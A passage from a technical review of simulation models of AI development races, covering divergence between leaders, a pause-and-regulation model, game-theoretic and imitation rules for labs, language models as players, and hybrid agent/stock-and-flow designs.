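| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
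| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but barely changes how often the gaps close. Slow capital mostly delays the divergence. In the middle group, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after twenty years, so some of the leads labeled "decisive" are very modest.

In total, 2,024 runs reached a hundredfold gap. Technology's feedback on itself drove 1,942 of them, the hardware loop drove 80 and the flywheel drove 2. Sytsma takes this as evidence that dominance doesn't require an intelligence explosion. That is true in the model, but dominance rarely occurs there without one.

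The range chosen for $\lambda_T$ accounts for most of the divergence, so it would be a mistake to read these shares as probabilities. Sytsma drew $\lambda_T$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500, had a positive value. Within the chosen ranges, any positive value eventually makes the gaps widen. More than three quarters of the runs with a positive $\lambda_T$ reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest.

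The upper end of the range is based on AI software efficiency, which doubles about every six months (a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year). If automated research made progress four times as fast, a leader who alone had it would gain an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma assumes that half of this gain applies to technology in general and that a quarter of the advantage remains after rivals copy the leader, which leaves about 0.5 a year.

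But 0.5 is the speed at which the gap widens, which is the role of $\phi$ in the equation, whereas $\lambda_T$ multiplies the gap. If we ignore the other loops, a constant push of 0.5 against a catch-up rate of 0.15 would make the technology gap level off at 3.3, a 28-fold lead. A $\lambda_T$ of 0.5 makes the logarithm itself grow exponentially. The units check doesn't reveal the error because a logarithm of a ratio has no units, so both coefficients are rates per year.

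Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its expansion of hardware, while "ecosystem containment" limits the use of its AI in other countries. In runs with an intelligence explosion, even the strongest denial prevented a hundredfold gap only 11.5% of the time, and the strongest containment did so 0.8% of the time. In runs without one, they prevented it 92.8% and 19.3% of the time, respectively.

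The interventions had a weak effect on intelligence explosions partly because they were small. Medium-strength denial lowers $\lambda_T$ by 0.04, which turns few values between 0 and 0.5 negative. Sytsma's conclusion that timing matters more than force doesn't hold in all the runs. Acting earlier did help against intelligence explosions, but in the other runs, tripling the force of denial without changing its timing raised its success rate from 30.1% to 92.8%.

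The model has no stock of safety knowledge, and Sytsma assumes that AI developers never lose control of their systems. It models who gets rich, so anyone studying the dangers of a race would have to add them to the model.

### The AI Safety Camp model for pausing AI

In *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, from the 2026 AI Safety Camp research programme, WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues wanted to model how advances in AI lead to public harm and then to rules that limit further advances. They first tried to build the model directly in Insight Maker, a modelling tool, but ended up with detailed pieces that they couldn't connect. They made progress after writing causal stories in plain English. Part of the team then looked for evidence for and against the stories while the others drew them as maps. They turned the maps into stocks and flows only after that.

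The finished model has three layers. *Reality* contains the technology and the market, *Perception* contains present and future harms, and *Response* contains the politics, including activism, industry influence and regulation. Each layer feeds the next, and regulation feeds back from Response to Reality.

There are four main sets of causal links:

- Capability reinforces itself, because better AI provides better research tools and attracts investment.
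- Safety research also benefits from better AI, but the systems it has to control become more powerful at the same time.
- Harm to the public and fear of losing control create grievances, which lead to regulation that slows capability.
- Activists speed up the path from harm to regulation, and vested interests obstruct it.

The obstruction can itself become a reinforcing loop. As the economy comes to depend on AI, the industry has more money to lobby against a pause, so growth continues.

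Every quantity is on a scale from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means full AGI, and the team says that many of the model's assumptions stop holding there. A common scale makes it easy to connect a quantity such as public anger to one such as computing power. But the modeller has to invent the conversion between them, and the units check no longer helps because nothing has units.

The main finding is that the path from a new capability to a new rule has many steps, each with some loss and delay. Witnesses may not report an incident, the public may not hear of it, and legislators may not act. WillPetillo and colleagues infer that a mild transparency law could be more valuable than it seems if it makes governments respond much faster to later incidents.

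They also built a small separate model in which a *capacity* feeds itself and a *limiter* holds it back. They report that the capacity takes one of three shapes, depending on whether the gap between the two turns into new limits more slowly than, as fast as, or faster than it turns into new capacity. They give this result in words, so the following derivation is a reconstruction, and their equations may differ in detail.

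Let $C$ be the capacity, $L$ the limiter and $G = C - L$ the gap. Suppose the gap adds to capacity at a rate $r$ and to the limiter at a rate $c$:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = rG, \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = cG.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = (r - c)\,G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad G(t) = G_0\, e^{(r-c)t},$$

where $G_0$ is the gap at the start. The gap grows at the rate $r - c$, and capacity grows in proportion to the gap. If $r > c$, the gap widens exponentially and so does capacity. If $r = c$, the gap stays constant and capacity rises in a straight line. If $r < c$, the gap closes and capacity levels off at $C_0 + rG_0/(c-r)$, where $C_0$ is its starting value.

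For example, let capacity start at 1, the limiter at 0, and $r$ be 0.5 a year. After ten years capacity is about 23 if $c = 0.25$ and 6 if $c = 0.5$. If $c = 1$, it has almost levelled off at 2. The starting values change the height of the curve but not its shape.

The small model also shows why losing information along the path matters. Suppose regulators would respond at $c = 1$ if all the information about harm reached them, but it goes through four steps and each passes on only 80%. The effective rate is $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, which is below $r = 0.5$, so capacity grows exponentially instead of levelling off, even though no single step looks like a serious failure.

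Delay can have a similar effect. If the limiter responds to a past value of the gap, even $c = 1$ fails to stabilise the process once the delay exceeds about 1.2 years.

The full model is weak evidence about real regulation. The team hasn't yet varied its parameters systematically to see which results hold. They also took implausible output to mean that the logic needed revising, and they see the diagram, more than the simulation, as the source of insight. This is a reasonable way to clarify one's own beliefs, but a poor way to find outcomes nobody has thought of, because the builders revise the model whenever it surprises them.

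### Common faults

Some stocks have no measurable counterpart. *Mathematical Formulation of the Simulation*, an appendix about American export controls and Chinese investment, has a variable for the state of the "global technology regime", which drifts towards "bifurcation". The appendix gives no measure for this variable, so no observation could show that its value is wrong. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of two competing nations, ties national power in AI to total computing capability in zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is $10^{21}$ calculations per second). Computing capability may be a poor measure of power, but people can estimate it and argue about it. Scales from 0 to 1 fall somewhere in between. Critics may call them falsely precise, and a modeller can partly answer this by stating what an observer would see at 0.3 or 0.6.

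Another mistake is to model sudden incidents as smooth rates. The AI Safety Camp team did this knowingly, replacing headline accidents with an average "incident rate". Suppose a major accident has a constant chance of happening, once every five years on average, and regulators act only after one. There is an 18% chance of an accident in the first year and a 14% chance of none in the first ten. If capability grows by half each year, it will be 1.5 times its starting level after one year and 58 times after ten. A smooth rate replaces these different futures with one in which regulation tightens a little every year.

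Models also tend to grow. WillPetillo and colleagues describe this as a constant problem, since each part of their model could have become its own model. They expanded a part only if it was important to the overall behaviour, its output disagreed with known patterns, and fixing the disagreement required new inputs. *Closing the Loop*, a textbook chapter on using models with decision makers, recommends modelling a problem instead of a system, because otherwise there is no rational basis for leaving anything out. For example, a model of "AI governance" could include almost anything, but a modeller asking how long after an accident a pause would take effect can leave out most of the chip industry.

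Missing balancing loops are the most serious of these faults in a race model, because they can produce runaway growth that wouldn't happen in reality. One way to find them is to run the model to extremes and ask what would have stopped the growth. In Sytsma's technology equation, a gap of 1 with $\lambda_T = 0.5$ would grow to 148 in ten years even without the other loops, a lead of about $10^{64}$ to one. Long before that, the follower would have copied, bought or stolen some of the technology.

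Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would end up very large but finite. Its final size depends on the strength of this feedback loop. Take a self-reinforcing gap with $dT/dt = 0.1T - mT^2$, where $m$ is the strength of the loop and is zero in Sytsma's model. If $m = 0.02$, the leader's technology ends up 148 times as good as the follower's, and if $m = 0.05$, about seven times as good.

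## Giving labs and states rules for decisions

Unlike the countries in Richardson's model, the agents in a hybrid model can change how they react, but only if the modeller specifies what each agent observes, what its goals are, what it can do and how it revises its behaviour.

In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants saw both players' last moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. They wanted to earn money and could play Safe or Unsafe. The experimenters left open only how participants would respond, which was what they wanted to find out.

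All four items are harder to specify for a real lab. It can see a rival's released models but not the rival's safety share. The modeller also has to decide how much a lab minds losing, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman called *enmity*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) writes enmity as $e$ and gives a firm a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, $1-e$ if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. At $e=0$ the firm doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Hostile states presumably have a higher $e$ than most companies.

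States also have different options, such as restricting chip exports or funding a public AI project. An agent can choose only from the options the modeller gives it, so the model can forecast a pause only if pausing is one of them.

### Rules from game theory

Under a game-theoretic rule, each agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff given what the others do. The modeller looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

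*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI arrives. The expected payoff to the firms from achieving AGI is positive below a critical market size and negative above it, but they race in both cases.

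A much simpler model, which is not theirs, shows how results like these can arise. Each of $n$ identical firms puts a share $s$ of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its fraction of the industry's total speed. If it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability $ks$, where $k$ measures how dangerous speed is. A safe winner gains 1, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. Firm $i$ then expects

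$$U_i = \frac{s_i(1-ks_i) - k\sum_j s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s_i$ to zero, and then making all the shares equal, gives $s = (n-1)/\big(k(3n-1)\big)$. With $k=1$, the results are:

| Firms | Share for speed | Risk of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff to a firm that drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
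| 4 | 27% | 27% | −0.09 | −0.27 |

With four firms, everybody expects to lose. But a firm that dropped out while the others carried on would expect to lose more, because it would still suffer if a catastrophe happened and would have no chance of winning the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work.

The simple model can't reproduce another result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. In that case, a cap on computing power could raise the risk of catastrophe, although it would also delay AGI.

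The effect of adding labs depends on where the danger comes from. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two labs put 11% of their computing capacity into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. This calculation holds the industry's total danger at a given speed constant as labs are added, so each lab accounts for less of it. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, the pressure to race peaks at three labs and then declines, though the total risk still rises.

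The models also differ on how rivals respond when one lab commits to caution. According to UChicago Harris, if one company credibly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow down in response to a small slowdown by one lab only if the prize is more than $N(N-2)$ times the value that each of the $N$ labs keeps whether it wins or not. This is always true with two labs, but with four the prize has to be more than eight times that value. If it is smaller, the rivals speed up.

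### Why cheaper safety may not lower the risk

*Information Hazards in AI Races* describes a *safety-performance tradeoff* in which developers must divide resources between performance, which raises their chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. Robert Trager and four colleagues built a model of this tradeoff, and Modeling Cooperation worked with Trager to turn it into a web app. Their introduction to the app begins with a puzzle in which researchers discover a cheap way to make AI safer and tell every company about it, but a few years later AI is as risky as before.

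The explanation is *risk compensation*. A company could use the discovery to build the same AI with less risk, or to build a more powerful AI with the same risk as before. Seat belts also tempt people to take more risks, but some of the benefit usually remains, whereas competition between companies can eliminate all of it.

This happens in the simple model above. With three firms, halving $k$ makes each firm double the share it puts into speed, from 25% to 50%, so the risk of catastrophe stays at 25%. At $k=0.25$ the firms put everything into speed. They can't go any faster, so further improvements do lower the risk, to 10% at $k=0.1$.

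Trager and colleagues' model has a similar limit, the *performance boundary*, where more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. This has an odd implication: small safety improvements help most when companies are careless, because careless companies are already at the boundary, while somewhat careful ones still have room to speed up in response. An improvement can even increase the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is unlikely in practice because it requires overly restrictive assumptions.

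Labs that respond to better safety research by speeding up may cancel only part of its benefit. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%, so about a quarter of the gain is lost. The paper applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can lower the risk but can't slow the race.

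I expect the size of this effect to vary a lot between models, so a hybrid should let each lab reconsider its speed after every safety improvement.

### Rules from imitation

Agents that imitate look at how others are doing and tend to copy whoever does better, so they don't need to work out an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses this rule in the idealised AI race that Cimpeanu and colleagues later moved onto networks. In the 2019 version, 100 developers compete in pairs.

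In their short race, the prize is 10,000 and a safe developer needs 100 rounds to reach it. An unsafe developer is $s=1.5$ times as fast and saves the cost of safety, but loses everything with probability $p_r$. Some developers are always safe and some always unsafe. Others start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. A developer who earns $f_A$ adopts the strategy of one who earns $f_B$ with probability

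$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly earnings affect whether one developer copies another. At $\beta=0$, the probability of copying is 50% whatever the two earn. At $\beta=0.1$, the value in the paper, a developer copies someone who earns 10 more with probability 73% and someone who earns 30 more with probability 95%.

Suppose $p_r$ is 60%. If we ignore the small sums that developers earn or spend along the way, their average earnings per round are:

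| | Opponent safe | Opponent unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer** | 60 | 30 |

Two safe developers split 100 per round. An unsafe developer who beats a safe one gets 150 per round because it finishes sooner, but it keeps the money only 40% of the time. Being unsafe still pays better against either type of opponent, so unsafe development spreads until everyone averages 30 per round instead of 50.

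Developers are better off all being safe than all being unsafe when $s(1-p_r)<1$, which means $p_r > 1-1/s$, or 33% here. Safety spreads only if safe developers earn more than unsafe ones against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. This requires $50+0 > (150+75)(1-p_r)$, so $p_r$ must exceed 78% here, or $1-1/(3s)$ for other speeds.

Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the *dilemma zone*, where regulating unsafe behaviour helps. Above 78%, developers choose safety without being forced to. Below 33%, in the *innovation zone*, forcing them to be safe does them more harm than good. The dilemma zone grows when more than two developers compete, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

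A very long race changes the advice. If the prize is a million rounds away, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and safe strategies usually spread. A dilemma zone remains, but developers in it are now so cautious that they reduce their own average earnings, which weaker monitoring would raise.

"Better" here means better for the developers, because the paper measures social welfare by their average payoff. Even when the damage spreads, only participants in the race share it. Counting harm to bystanders would shrink the innovation zone, so the model gives little support for leaving a dangerous technology unregulated.

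People also imitate less reliably than the formula suggests. With a strong response to earnings ($\beta=2$), the four-strategy model by Fernández Domingos and Han predicts mostly Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60% and mostly Safe play at 90%. Their participants showed no such switch. The model fits their behavior best with frequent random changes of strategy and $\beta=0.01$, which gives a player only a 62% chance of copying someone who earns 50 more.

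Imitation takes little computation to simulate and suits an industry with many small developers. It is less convincing for three leading labs, which have few others to copy. They also can't learn by imitation about a disaster that nobody has experienced.

### Language models as players

A language model can choose an agent's actions from a written description, so the modeller doesn't need a formula for every situation. Role-playing games with human experts have the same advantage, but they are too slow for thousands of runs.

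*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the same two-player race that Fernández Domingos and Han had given to people. It compared 60 trajectories from each of seven models with 340 human ones. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

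Models can have a similar average to people and still behave differently. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, but all of Opus 5's trajectories and 93% of Sonnet 5's fell into just two. The best predictor of people's next move was the opponent's last move, but the best predictor of GPT-5-nano's was the gap between the players. Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did when it was high.

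The prompt mattered even more. Describing a company's executive as a risk-lover instead of a cautious person raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's own taste for risk had hardly mattered. The descriptions a modeller writes for each lab may therefore determine the result.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model understood the game, but they used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024 that is not one of the seven. Its answers were correct 97% of the time when it had to recall the rules, but only 22% when it had to work out how a move changed the state of the race and 17% when it had to work out expected payoffs.

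In another test of Qwen, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the game in different stories. The story affected Qwen's play when P meant Safe but not when Q did, although the game was identical. Newer and larger models may well do better, but the study doesn't show that the seven models understood the race.

Only two small OpenAI models played in larger groups. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results don't support the game-theoretic prediction that players race harder when they have more competitors, but they are only weak evidence against it because the payoffs and the prompt also changed with the number of players.

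### One lab, 20% behind

The three kinds of rule can lead to different decisions in the same situation. One example is the two-player race with a maximum risk of 90%, after six rounds. The leader has played Unsafe three times and then Safe three times, so it is at 7.5 steps. The other lab has played Safe throughout and is at 6 steps, 20% behind.

A lagging lab that calculates its payoffs will now play Unsafe. In this game only a winner or tied winner can suffer a setback, so the lab risks nothing unless it catches up. This round, Unsafe yields 2.4 instead of 1 if the leader plays Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the leader plays Unsafe. Catching up is also worth the risk. If the leader stays Safe and the race lasts four more rounds, playing Unsafe in all four gives the lab a narrow lead and a 36% risk of a setback. It averages about 73 points this way, instead of 9 if it stays Safe.

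A lab that follows the imitation rule will play Safe, because it has been using the always-safe strategy, which ignores the gap. It may switch strategies after the race, once it has compared its earnings with other developers'.

If a language model decides for the lab, the decision depends on which model the modeller chose. At this level of risk, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played Unsafe 70% of the time, GPT-5-nano about 15% and Opus 5 almost never. These are averages over whole races, so the rates for a lab in this position could differ.

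A modeller could also fit a rule to human choices. In Fernández Domingos and Han's fullest regression, after both players chose Safe, being 1.5 steps behind rather than level multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.6. The evidence for this effect is weak, but such a rule lets the odds of choosing Unsafe rise as a player falls further behind. When the rules disagree this much, it makes sense to run the whole model with each one and see which conclusions hold under all of them.

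### Faults to look for in the rules

Some policy questions require a model whose agents differ. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) considers which of two developers should get cheaper computing power. It finds that, under many parameter values, it is better to subsidise the developer that cares less about safety, because the more careful one won't compromise its safety as much to compete. A model with identical developers can't distinguish between these two subsidies. Using the same language model to simulate every lab can cause a similar problem, even if each copy generates its own reasons.

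Another common fault is to let every lab know exactly what its rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this can affect how far firms push a technology. Suppose a firm would stop at a certain level of technology if its rival's technology stayed frozen. When firms see each other stop immediately, no equilibrium goes beyond that level, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they learn of it after a short, random delay, they can overshoot by an amount at most roughly proportional to the average delay. A modeller can allow for this by giving each lab a late and noisy estimate of its rivals' progress, and varying the delay and noise between runs.

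A rule that someone has tuned to produce the expected race is harder to spot. Li Gan is unusually open about such tuning in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan assumes that three racing labs put half of their computing capacity into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose that share. The contest accounts for 94% of the extra pressure to race, but Gan acknowledges that the assumed share largely determines this figure. The results for two or four labs are more informative because Gan didn't fit the model to them, but they still depend on the fitted strength of the contest. At half that strength, three labs would put only 8% of their capacity into capability research.

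The choice of game can have the same effect as tuning a number. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models largely assume a winner-takes-all race, although AI development needn't work that way. One check is whether the agents ever do anything other than race, as the two firms in Choi and colleagues' model do. Those firms may launch too early when the danger is low and may hold back too much when it is higher. When it is higher still, neither launches early, which is also what they would have chosen together. If a modeller's labs race at every level of danger, the cause is probably an assumption in the labs' rules.

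## Connecting the two parts

When a lab orders chips, it adds to world demand, which affects what the lab pays for chips next year. If the lab is an agent and the chip market is a set of stocks, the modeller has to specify the *coupling*: which variables pass between the two parts, in which direction, and when. *Hybrid simulation challenges and opportunities* (Eldabi, Brailsford and colleagues, 2018) found that published hybrids often present each part separately without clearly explaining what the parts exchange. It suggests that guidance for hybrid modellers should focus on the links.

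### Sequential, interfaced and integrated designs

Swinerd (2014), in *On the design of hybrid simulation models*, sorts hybrids into three designs, which Swinerd had earlier proposed with Ken McNaught.

In a *sequential* design, one part runs to the end and its output becomes the other part's input. For example, a model of land use in China first uses stocks and flows to calculate how much land the country needs for each purpose, then allocates that land on a map. A race modeller could forecast the world's chip supply to 2035, then let simulated labs compete for it. This is reasonable if the labs are too small to affect the supply, but not if their orders lead chipmakers to build new factories.

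The agent-based part can also run first. In a 1999 study that Swinerd describes, Homer needed a curve for how ready a repair company's engineers were to meet demand but had no data for it, so Homer generated the curve with a small agent-based model of individual engineers. A race modeller could simulate labs at various distances behind a rival, record the average safety share at each distance, and use that curve in a larger stock-and-flow model. But the curve stays fixed, so the labs can't learn to react differently.

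In an *interfaced* design, the two parts run independently and the modeller combines their outputs. Swinerd found no published example that joined agents to stocks and flows, and so built one. In it, pollution spreads while people who don't know about it move around, and the risk depends on where both end up. In a technology race, labs might develop AI that helps hackers while governments improve their cyber defences, and the danger at any date would depend on how far the hackers' abilities exceed the defences. This design suits questions in which neither side reacts to the other.

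In an *integrated* design, the two parts exchange information throughout the run. For example, labs' spending might affect regulation, which then affects their spending. Swinerd recommends an interfaced design if the parts don't depend on each other, a sequential one if they do but there is no feedback, and an integrated one if there is feedback. Most questions about an AI race therefore need an integrated design, because labs change the conditions they later respond to.

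Researchers define and classify hybrid models differently. Brailsford, Eldabi and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid simulation modelling in operational research*, don't count separate models as a hybrid even if the modeller combines their results, which seems to exclude the interfaced design. Nguyen, Howick and Megiddo (2024), in *A framework for conceptualising hybrid system dynamics and agent-based simulation models*, list six designs. They originally told modellers to choose a design before working out the links, but dropped this step because it was impractical and didn't help with the links. It is probably better to list what each part needs from the other and name the design afterwards.

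### Where the stocks belong

In a 2011 paper on ecology, Vincenot and colleagues described four ways to combine the two kinds of model, which differ mainly in where the stocks are. A modeller can use more than one in the same model.

| Case | Race example | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a stock-and-flow environment | All labs draw on one supply of chips and one level of public trust | How do labs change the conditions they share? |
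| Stocks inside agents | Each lab has its own cash, computing capacity and backlog of safety problems | Why do labs that start out alike drift apart? |
| Several environments | The United States, China and the Gulf states each have their own power supply and regulation | Does a strict rule in one country move development to another? |
| Switching between methods | A thousand AI start-ups form one stock until only a few are left, which then become agents | How does a crowded industry turn into a race between a few firms? |

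As Nava Guerrero and colleagues point out, an agent may interact with several environments at once, as a lab with data centres in two countries would.

In Nguyen and colleagues' model of COVID-19 in care homes, each home is an agent containing a standard stock-and-flow model of an epidemic. Temporary staff are separate agents who carry the virus between homes. A model of a technology race could have the same structure, with labs in place of homes and researchers who carry ideas between labs when they change employers.

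Switching between a stock and individual agents saves computing time when there are many similar actors and avoids averaging errors when there are few. But a stock of a thousand firms doesn't record which firm was ahead. When the model turns the stock back into agents, the modeller has to draw each firm's properties from a distribution, so the firms' ranking is partly random.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, a stock can set an agent's properties, trigger a behaviour, limit what all the agents have in total, or change which agents interact. For instance, a high level of public anger might trigger a pause, the chip supply would limit the labs' combined purchases, and falling trust between two states might stop their labs from sharing research. The agents' properties, behaviour, totals and network can in turn change a flow.

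### One step of an integrated model

Suppose several labs buy chips from a shared stock. In each time step, the model does four things:

1. Each lab reads the stocks it can observe, such as the number of chips for sale.
2. Its decision rule turns this information into an action, here an order.
3. The model adds up the orders to get the outflow of chips.
4. The stock changes by its inflow minus its outflow, multiplied by the length of the step.

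If $K$ is the stock, $x_i$ is lab $i$'s own state, $R_i$ is its decision rule and $h$ is the length of the step, then

$$a_i = R_i\big(x_i(t),\, K(t)\big), \qquad K(t+h) = K(t) + h\Big(\text{inflow} - \sum_i a_i\Big).$$

The chips a lab has bought then become part of its own state, and the next step begins.

The order of these operations can decide who wins. Suppose 100,000 chips are for sale this month and three labs want 50,000 each. If the labs buy in turn and the stock updates after each purchase, the first two get all they want and the third gets nothing. A program that goes through the labs in the same order every month gives two of them a permanent advantage. If it shuffles the order, each lab gets 33,333 chips a month on average, but a randomly chosen lab gets none each month. If all three read the stock before anyone buys, as in the equations above, they order 150,000 chips and the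 stock falls to −50,000. To prevent this, the modeller has to add a rationing rule, such as giving each lab a third of the stock, which leaves them tied.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the order of updates as a table. In their model, care homes request temporary staff at the start of each day. The model then assigns the staff. Staffing levels and infectious visitors affect how fast the virus spreads inside each home. At the end of the day, the number of permanent staff in isolation determines how many temporary staff the home needs the next day.

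The length of the step also affects the result. Suppose the labs are short of computing capacity and order more at a yearly rate of three times the shortfall, and cut back in the same way when they have too much. If they check the shortfall monthly, they close a quarter of it each time, and 3% is left after a year. If they check every six months, they order one and a half times what they need, then cut back too far, in swings that gradually die out. If they check once a year, they order three times what they need, which leaves a surplus twice the size of the original shortfall, and each later swing is twice as large as the one before.

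These swings are realistic only if real labs set their budgets once a year and stick to them. Otherwise, they are an artefact of the program. The modeller can distinguish the two by updating the stocks weekly while the labs decide at whatever interval real labs do. Events can also trigger an update, for example when a lab releases a model or public anger passes a threshold. The modeller can then check the stocks' time step by halving it and running the model again. If the results change noticeably, the step was too long.

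### A hybrid model of a research project

*A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (Pessoa, Naess and colleagues, 2025) simulates an oil and gas research project with 15 tasks and a deadline of 156 weeks. Each task and each team member is an agent. Early tasks, such as feasibility studies, take 16 to 22 units of work and have a 42–50% chance of needing rework. The final tasks take 5 to 10 units and have a 10–18% chance. Team members take the first task available and get faster with experience.

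The stock-and-flow part follows the work from "to do" through an internal quality check and a client review to "approved", and some of it flows back for rework. Each week, the model adds up the effort remaining on the tasks and uses the totals to set these flows. In return, the team members receive a number called *schedule pressure*:

$$SP = \min\left(\frac{E}{T\,N},\; 3\right).$$

Here $E$ is the remaining effort, $T$ is the number of weeks left and $N$ is the size of the team. With five people and about 200 units of work, the pressure starts at roughly 0.25. If 100 units were left ten weeks before the deadline, the pressure would be 2. The team works faster under moderate pressure but slows down when the pressure is severe.

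This link could be adapted to a race by replacing the deadline with a rival's expected finish date. Each lab's progress would then increase the pressure on the other, and labs under severe pressure would slow down, which few race models allow for.

Pessoa and colleagues compared a project whose tasks could all run in parallel with one whose tasks had to run in strict order. They report 88 weeks for the parallel project and 208 for the sequential one in their table of results, but 72 and 171 in their text. A third of the tasks in the sequential project missed the deadline, but its tasks spent 88% less time in rework than those in the parallel project, 3 task-weeks instead of 25.

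They attribute the fall to errors spreading between overlapping tasks. But each task in the model has a fixed chance of needing rework, regardless of other tasks, so it is hard to see how errors could spread. The fall may instead occur because faulty tasks wait longer for a free team member when many tasks need attention.

The model also estimates how mature the technology is by converting the share of tasks completed into a probability, using the spread of results across many runs. The probability passes 90% at about week 70 in the parallel project and after week 200 in the sequential one. Every task counts equally and maturity has no effect on the agents, so this estimate is just another measure of progress.

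Changing the team size gave the strangest results. In the parallel project, going from one person to four cut the duration from 377 weeks to 88, and adding more people made little difference. In the sequential project, teams of one, two, four and five finished, but teams of three, seven and ten got stuck after 7, 11 and 9 tasks respectively. They were still stuck when the simulation ran for 600 weeks.

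Pessoa and colleagues trace this to the way the model allocates work. Team members keep a task through its reviews and any rework, so everyone can be occupied when the next task becomes available. They also say the result agrees with earlier findings that large teams coordinate badly. That seems too generous, because a real manager would reassign somebody within 600 weeks, and poor coordination wouldn't stop three people and leave four unaffected. This looks like a deadlock in the program, the kind of artefact that a search for surprising trajectories will often find.

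Pessoa and colleagues call the model a proof of concept and use invented parameters. They also doubt that five people could complete an offshore project in 156 weeks.

### A hybrid model of technology spreading among nations

Swinerd and McNaught modelled how consumer technologies spread around the world, with nations as the agents. Swinerd and McNaught (2012), in *Getting the most out of a international diffusion model through evolutionary programming*, explain why each part uses the method it does. The overall timing of adoption is well described by equations such as the Bass model, which in its usual form is

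$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(p + q\,\frac{A}{N}\right)(N - A).$$

Here $A$ is the number of adopters out of $N$ nations, $p$ is the rate at which nations adopt on their own, and $q$ measures how strongly they follow others. Agent-based models suit individual decisions, so each nation is an agent that decides for itself. A second stock-and-flow module represents how a nation weighs influences from inside and outside its borders. A nation can influence others by adopting a technology or by coming under growing pressure to adopt it.

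The model has eight adjustable parameters. Swinerd and McNaught set them with a search method called differential evolution, which starts with a set of candidate settings (here 80) and repeatedly mixes and alters them, keeping the ones that fit better. They measured fit by the rank correlation between the simulated and actual years of adoption, which shows how closely the order in which nations adopted in the simulation matches the real order. They did this for nine technologies, including mobile phones, satellite television and broadband, with data on 70 to 209 nations for each.

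The fitted model consistently improved on a baseline, and for all but one technology the best settings compared well with earlier research on diffusion. The improvement is not surprising, since the search selected settings that raised the score. The score is a rank correlation, which ignores dates, so a model that predicted every adoption ten years late could still get a perfect score. The data also make a country that was slow to publish statistics look like a slow adopter, because a nation's year of adoption is the first year in which either of two databases reports any users.

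Swinerd and McNaught (2014), in *Simulating the diffusion of technological innovation*, compared the model's predictions with the actual spread of mobile phones, fixed internet and fixed broadband. A later paper, *Comparing a simulation model with various analytic models*, compared the model with a much simpler statistical one. Including social influence between nations improved the predicted order, but which of four forms the modellers used made no significant difference.

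Records of who adopted a technology and when may show race modellers that nations influence each other, but not which rule the nations follow. The rule matters because different rules can lead a lagging lab to opposite decisions.

### No hybrid of the AI race yet

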